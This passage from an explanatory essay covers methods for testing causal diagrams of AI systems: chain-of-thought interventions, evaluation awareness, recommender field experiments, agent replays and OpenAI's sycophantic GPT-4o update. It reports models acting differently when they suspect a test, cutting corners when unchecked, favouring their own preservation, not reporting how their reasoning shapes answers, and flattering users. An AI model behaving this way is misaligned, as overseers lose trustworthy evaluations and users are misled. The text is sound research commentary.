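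When DeepSeek-R1 multiplied three-digit numbers, corrupting the written steps cut its accuracy from 99% to 65%. Corrupting the earlier thinking had almost no effect, but the researchers kept the written steps fixed in that test, so it could not detect any influence the thinking had through those steps.

The diagrams also changed between the two studies. In the 2024 study, GPT-4's answers to school maths problems fitted the chain. In the 2025 study, corrupting the reasoning lowered its accuracy on such problems only from 94.6% to 93.2%, and Fu and colleagues concluded that neither the reasoning nor the instruction affected the answer. A diagram obtained this way may therefore depend as much on how the researchers corrupted the text as on the model.

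Later experiments have used interventions that leave the reasoning more natural. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts hints into the thinking of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models, then counts how often an expected item disappears from their answers. It finds that the reasoning shapes the answers but the models do not report this. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reverses only the recommended direction in a navigation model's reasoning. This also changes the model's decisions, which shows that the text matters, but a model that simply copied the word "left" or "right" would behave the same way.

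Other researchers cut the model's reasoning short. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) stops it after each sentence and asks for an answer, to find the point at which the model has settled on one. Later sentences may have no effect on the answer. However, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) cautions that when researchers cut the text just before an important step, the model may work out the same answer from what remains. In that case, an unchanged answer would not show that the step had no influence in the full reasoning.

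Researchers also disagree about what these interventions change. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that written reasoning can help through its content, through the extra computation the model does while writing it, or by organising the model's internal activity. The paper therefore gives most weight to experiments that keep the amount of computation fixed. Swapping digits, as Bao and colleagues did, roughly meets this condition because the text stays about the same length. But the new digits also change the model's internal activity, so the swap cannot separate the effect of the written content from the effect of that activity.

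The models in these studies are well behind the current best. Lindsey reported that newer models write out less of their thinking, so an arrow from reasoning to answer that was strong in DeepSeek-R1 could be weaker in them.

### Models that recognise a test

Editing a scenario to change one variable can also make the scenario look more like a test to a capable language model. If the model behaves differently when a scenario looks like a test, the experimenter measures the combined effect of both changes.

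Suppose a model cuts corners in 10% of tasks when it expects someone to check its work and in 30% when it doesn't. To measure this effect, a tester adds a sentence saying that nobody will check. If the sentence makes the model suspect a test in two-thirds of runs, and it never cuts corners when suspicious, it will cut corners in 10% of all runs. The tester would see no difference and might wrongly leave the arrow from oversight to behaviour out of the diagram.

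*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often remarked that it might be in a test. Telling a model that the situation is real may not help much. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model with a trained marker behaviour that is sensitive to whether the model is being evaluated. The marker almost disappeared when the prompt stated that the scenario was not an evaluation, but fell much less when the prompt stated that the model was in deployment, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation.

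Researchers can also try to suppress a model's awareness of tests by altering its internal activity, but this can have side effects. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used this method to check its measurements of how often models favour their own preservation. In a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, increasing awareness reduced the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%, while suppressing it changed almost nothing, which suggests that awareness had not distorted the original measurement much. In a Qwen3 model, however, suppressing awareness lowered the rate from 33.2% to 22.4%, and increasing it also lowered the rate, to 27.0%. One would expect opposite effects if only awareness had changed, although this model's results also varied a lot.

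Misbehaviour in a test is ambiguous too, because a model may be doing what it thinks the researchers want to see. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) altered GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity in directions associated with sycophancy and with scheming. Both changes raised the model's awareness of being tested by a similar amount. So a model that resists shutdown in a staged scenario might be trying to stay running, or it might be acting as the scenario seems to call for.

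This problem hardly arises for the small agents in the prisoner's dilemma or the apple world, because they weren't trained on text about AI tests. For language models, testers could add a control edit that looks just as artificial but doesn't change the variable of interest. In the example of the unchecked work, this could be an equally conspicuous sentence about the office's opening hours. If that sentence also made the model cut fewer corners, testers would know that part of the measured effect came from the editing.

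## What can data from deployed systems show?

Companies that run recommenders and language models record what their systems did and how people responded. The recorded situations are unedited, so editing can't distort the results. But an analyst has to infer the effects of interventions from whatever happened to vary, because nobody set any variables from outside.

### What logs can refute

A diagram implies that certain variables are independent once others are known, and logs can show that they are not. Suppose an analyst draws the recommender as posts → opinion → clicks, with no direct arrow from posts to clicks. Among users with the same opinion, the post a user saw should then not help predict whether they click. If, in a large sample, 50% of users with opinion 1 click after a neutral post and only 40% click after a polarising one, the diagram is wrong.

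If the two rates match, the diagram passes the test, but so does a rival diagram in which users' existing opinions determine both which posts they see and what they click on. Only the first diagram admits a control incentive on opinion. Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* that methods based on independence tests often return a class of graphs that fit the data equally well, and warn that people who use these methods easily read too much into the result.

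The simple recommender diagram is even harder to refute. It has an arrow between every pair of its three variables, so it implies no independence, and any log would fit it. The fuller version can be tested because it implies that, among users for whom the system has the same estimate, the posts they see should not depend on their original opinions. To check this, the company would need a separate measure of those opinions, such as a survey. If users with the same estimate but different opinions saw different posts, the system would probably be getting information about their opinions in some way that the diagram leaves out.

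Hidden common causes can produce correlations where there is no influence. Suppose that posts have no effect on users. On quiet days, 20% of posts are political and 10% of users are stirred up, while on days with major news the figures are 80% and 50%. If the two kinds of day are equally common, 42% of users who see a political post are stirred up, compared with 18% of those who see an apolitical one. Analyzing the two kinds of day separately removes the difference, but only if someone has recorded which days had major news.

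Engineers have an advantage here because they know which inputs the recommender receives. If they log all of them, they can compare users who had identical inputs but received different posts, since nothing else should have influenced which post each user received. This works only if the system chooses partly at random, because otherwise users with identical inputs would all receive the same post.

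### When successful control hides an influence

Inferring a missing arrow from a missing correlation requires assuming *faithfulness*, which means that variables are independent only when the structure of the graph implies it. The usual defence of this assumption is that it fails only if effects cancel out exactly, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, points out that control systems cancel out effects by design.

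Suppose a thermostat tries to keep a room at 20°C over four days:

| Temperature without heating | Degrees added by the heater | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0°C | 16.1 | 20.1°C |
| 8.0°C | 11.9 | 19.9°C |
| 12.0°C | 7.9 | 19.9°C |
| 16.0°C | 4.1 | 20.1°C |

The heater determines whether the room is at 20°C or 4°C, yet the correlation between heating and room temperature is 0.02. The correlation between heating and the unheated temperature is almost exactly −1, although the thermostat senses only the room temperature. An analyst with this log might conclude that the heater responds to the weather and has no effect on the room.

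Kennaway found the same pattern in a simulated controller that adjusts its output O at a rate proportional to its error:

$$\frac{dO}{dt} = k(R - P), \qquad P = O + D$$

Here P is the controlled variable, R is its target and D is the outside disturbance. Over a million time steps, the output had a correlation of 0.002 with the controlled variable and −0.999 with the disturbance. Neither collecting more data nor making small changes to the controller would help.

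A recommender's logs could obscure its influence in the same way. Suppose its designers reward it for keeping each user's daily visit close to 40 minutes, and it shows more provocative posts on days when a user would otherwise leave early. Visits then last about 40 minutes however provocative the posts are. From the logs, provocative posts would appear not to affect visit length, even though the recommender is using them to control it. A recommender that maximises clicks has no fixed target to maintain, so its logs need not show this pattern.

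Overriding the controller's output reveals its influence on the controlled variable. If someone switches off the heater on the coldest day, the room falls to 4°C. Overriding the controlled variable itself is less reliable, because the controller compensates for the change. In Kennaway's example, a thermostat with a candle next to it stays at its set temperature by turning down the heating, so the rest of the room gets colder. This compensation is also evidence of a controller, so when something that ought to change a variable barely does, an investigator can look for one.

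### Posts to opinions

Field experiments override the recommender's output for randomly chosen users. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment during the 2020 US election with more than 20,000 participants each on Facebook and Instagram. The researchers replaced consenting users' algorithmic feeds with feeds that showed the newest posts first. The new feeds contained more political and untrustworthy content, and on Facebook less uncivil content. After three months, the researchers found no significant change in political knowledge, polarisation over issues or *affective polarisation*, meaning hostility towards the opposing party.

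A companion experiment removed reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds and also found no detectable effect on opinions, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). But both experiments changed many kinds of content at once, and influences in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski et al., 2024; revised version in *Science*, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 X users. A browser extension sent their feeds to a language model, which looked for political posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. The extension moved these posts down the feed for some users and added more of them for others. After a week, users who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale than their control group, and users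 who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The confidence intervals almost reach zero, with their nearest ends at 0.15 and −0.17 degrees, but the effects go in opposite directions, as we would expect if the diagram should have an arrow from posts to opinions.

A longer trial found a similar effect. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, such as feeds that promoted constructive posts or added reliable news. Over six months, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's feelings about the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees. All five estimates were in the same direction, but only two were individually significant. The trial found no significant effect on support for partisan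 violence or on empathy for the other side.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that removing the algorithm in 2020 may have done so little because a feed algorithm's effects can persist after it is removed. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among the 1,206 who had previously used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Among the 3,759 who had previously used the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no significant effect.

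The researchers' explanation depends on which accounts users follow, a variable missing from the recommender's diagram. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those accounts after the algorithm was turned off. A better diagram would have arrows from posts to followed accounts, and from followed accounts to later posts. Because of this path, a trial that turns the algorithm off understates the effect it has already had. People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently to the same posts, which could explain part of the difference.

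The experiments also differ in which opinions changed. Piccardi and colleagues found effects on affective polarisation, as did Stray and colleagues. Gauthier and colleagues found no such effect, but did find effects on views about policy and current events. A single "opinion" variable would hide this difference, just as the earlier opinion score hid the difference between two attitudes. The arrow from posts to opinions has good support, but its strength depends on the posts, the opinions and what users have already seen.

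### Posts to clicks

Experimenters can measure the effect of posts on users' activity more easily, because the platform or a browser extension records that activity. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes an eight-week experiment on the social network Bluesky. It assigned 2,000 US partisans to a feed that promoted engaging posts, a chronological feed, or one that gave less weight to politically extreme users. Northwestern University (2026) reports the experiment's results for users' own activity.

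| Experiment | Change to the feed | Effect on activity |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off, Facebook and Instagram | Substantial fall in time and activity |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on, X | Engagement up 0.14 standard deviations |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off, X | Engagement down 0.06 standard deviations, not significant |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts, X | No significant change in time, likes or reposts |
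| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings, three platforms | Minutes per day: Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 |
| Northwestern University | Engaging posts promoted, Bluesky | No significant change in posting, liking or sharing |

Replacing an entire algorithm can change activity a lot, while reordering some of the posts has small or mixed effects. These results support the claim that posts influence activity, but they measure the total influence, including any part that passes through opinions.

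The increase in time spent on X raises a question about the diagram's utility node. If X's algorithm maximised the time people spent on the site, outsiders with a browser extension should not have been able to increase it. Either the algorithm was not optimal, or it was optimising for something else, such as advertising revenue or activity on phones, which the extension could not reach. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms do not always have to choose between what is good for society and what is good for business. The result also gives reason for caution about assuming an optimal policy in incentive analysis, since a deployed recommender may miss available gains.

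### Opinions to clicks

The control incentive on opinion also requires an arrow from opinions to clicks. This is the hardest of the three to test because experimenters can change someone's feed but can't directly set their opinions. Stray and colleagues cite related experiments in which less polarised users liked and shared less polarising content. That supports the arrow, but it doesn't show whether changing opinions would raise or lower the total number of clicks.

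Trials that change posts can't easily show how much opinions affect clicks. In the invented recommender introduced earlier, political posts stir up half of users and raise average clicks per user from 2 to 4.5. An analyst might divide the 2.5 extra clicks by one half and conclude that each stirred-up user clicks five more times. The true figure is three, because political posts also bring one extra click from every user, regardless of opinion. The division would be valid only if posts affected clicks through opinions alone, but in the diagram they also affect clicks directly.

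The increase in follows on X is ambiguous for the same reason. Users may have followed conservative activists because their opinions had changed, or following the activists may have changed their opinions. Both changes came after the same random assignment, so the assignment cannot show which came first.

A better experiment would change users' opinions outside the platform and leave the feed alone. Stray and colleagues mention a review of techniques for reducing polarisation, mostly single sessions, which had an average effect of 5.4 degrees. This is more than three times the effect of their own feeds. Researchers could give such a session to randomly chosen users and compare their clicks with a control group's when both see the same posts. The session would have to change only the opinion of interest, with an effect that lasts long enough to measure.

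### What the trials leave out

In these trials, most people the participants interacted with still had ordinary feeds. If a platform changed everyone's feed, users would also see different posts because their friends were sharing different things, and politicians and journalists might write differently to reach them. Stray and colleagues expect these further effects to reduce polarisation more, but their design can't measure them. The trials also changed feeds only on desktop computers, although most people use social media mainly on phones.

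The length of an experiment also matters. Piccardi and colleagues changed feeds for only seven days, and the effects on anger and sadness they measured in the feed were no longer significant in the survey afterwards. Stray and colleagues think six months was probably enough, because users tend to adjust to a new algorithm within about three. But that adjustment is in how people use a platform, and their politics may take years to change.

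Even a perfect trial of this kind would show only how posts affect people, not why the recommender chose those posts. Finding out why requires retraining the recommender on users who respond differently, as in the earlier tests of mechanisms, and outside researchers can't do that on a live platform.

### Bots with identical histories

Researchers can test the recommender's side of the diagram with bots instead of people. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used bots that copied the viewing histories of 125 real users, many of them heavy consumers of far-right videos. Four bots watched the same 60 videos from a user's history. One then watched the user's next 60, while the others followed rules, such as always taking the top recommendation.

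Across 1,304 such runs, bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan on average than those watched by bots that copied the user. The difference was largest for users who watched the most far-right content. In a second experiment, bots switched from far-right to moderate videos. After about 30 videos, far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar, although some remained on the homepage.

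This is good evidence that viewing history affects recommendations. It doesn't show whether recommendations change opinions, because bots have no opinions. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also treat the copied history as the user's own preference, but earlier recommendations may have shaped what that user wanted to watch. They limit their conclusions to YouTube after its 2019 algorithm changes, and they compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

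### Replaying a recorded run

If an AI agent's developers have recorded every input and the seed of the random number generator, they can restart a run from any step, change one input and keep everything else the same.

Suppose a coding agent reads an error message and then deletes a folder. Its developers replay the run with a different message and the same seed, and the agent doesn't delete the folder. This shows that the deletion depended on the message in this case, which no comparison of averages could establish. A replay could also detect influences that cancel out across cases, like the effect of group membership on the two-version admissions test.

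The method can test only how the agent responds, not how users or other systems would then respond to the agent. If a changed input leads a chatbot to give a different answer, the record contains only the user's reply to the original answer. The developers can use a simulated user to reply, but then they are testing the simulation. The same problem arises when an agent deals with a live website or another company's system that the developers cannot restore to its earlier state.

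Even with the seed fixed, what the agent would have done after a different message depends on how the software assigns random numbers to actions. Suppose the agent waits with probability 0.6 and deletes with probability 0.4, and the random number for this step is 0.55. If the software assigns numbers from 0 to 0.6 to waiting, the agent waits. The changed message makes the probabilities equal, so numbers above 0.5 now mean deleting, and the agent deletes. But if the software puts deleting first, 0.55 means waiting both times. As in the earlier mood example, the two versions have the same action probabilities but can respond differently to the changed message in a single case, although here the developers can check which version they have.

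Researchers have used similar counterfactuals to identify which step made an agent fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. It collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent language-model systems and used other models to find the error by reading the logs. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, while the best method for identifying the step was right only 14.2% of the time. *AgenTracer* (2025) instead replays failed runs with corrected steps to produce labels, then trains a smaller model on them.

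*DoVer* (2025) tests each suspected cause by editing a message or plan and running the agents again. In its main experiments, these edits turned 18% to 28% of failed runs into successes and confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the suspected causes. It also found that several different edits could each repair the same run. A failure may therefore not be attributable to any single step.

An exact replay also requires the model to give the same output for the same input, which many services don't guarantee. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times, at a setting that should make it always pick the most likely next word, and got 80 different answers. The main cause was that the server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. This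 creates tiny rounding differences that occasionally change a word, and everything after that word can then change too. With software that made the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly.

Without such software, developers should also replay the run with nothing changed. If the agent deletes the folder in 90 of 100 unchanged replays and in 60 of 100 with the new message, the message reduces deletions on average. But the developers cannot tell what the agent would have done in the original case. The YouTube audit had the same limitation. Bots with identical histories still received different recommendations, so the audit repeated its experiments.

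### An update that flattered users

Companies sometimes test a path by accident when they change a deployed system. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This created the same kind of path through users' reactions as Composer's retraining. OpenAI thought the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thought users' ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because they can favour agreeable answers.

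Checks before release can miss such a path, as OpenAI's did. The new model's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI counted the users' approval in favour of the release, although it was as ambiguous as the feedback on Composer.

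The sequence resembles the loan experiment, in which researchers removed and then restored a path to reward, but it is weaker evidence about the path's effect. The update also changed how the model used memory and added newer data, and OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself. Withdrawing the update reversed all the changes at once. The episode therefore shows that the update made the model more sycophantic, but the explanation of the ratings' role is still OpenAI's own early assessment. To measure the ratings' effect, OpenAI would have to train two versions that differed only in whether users' ratings counted towards the reward.
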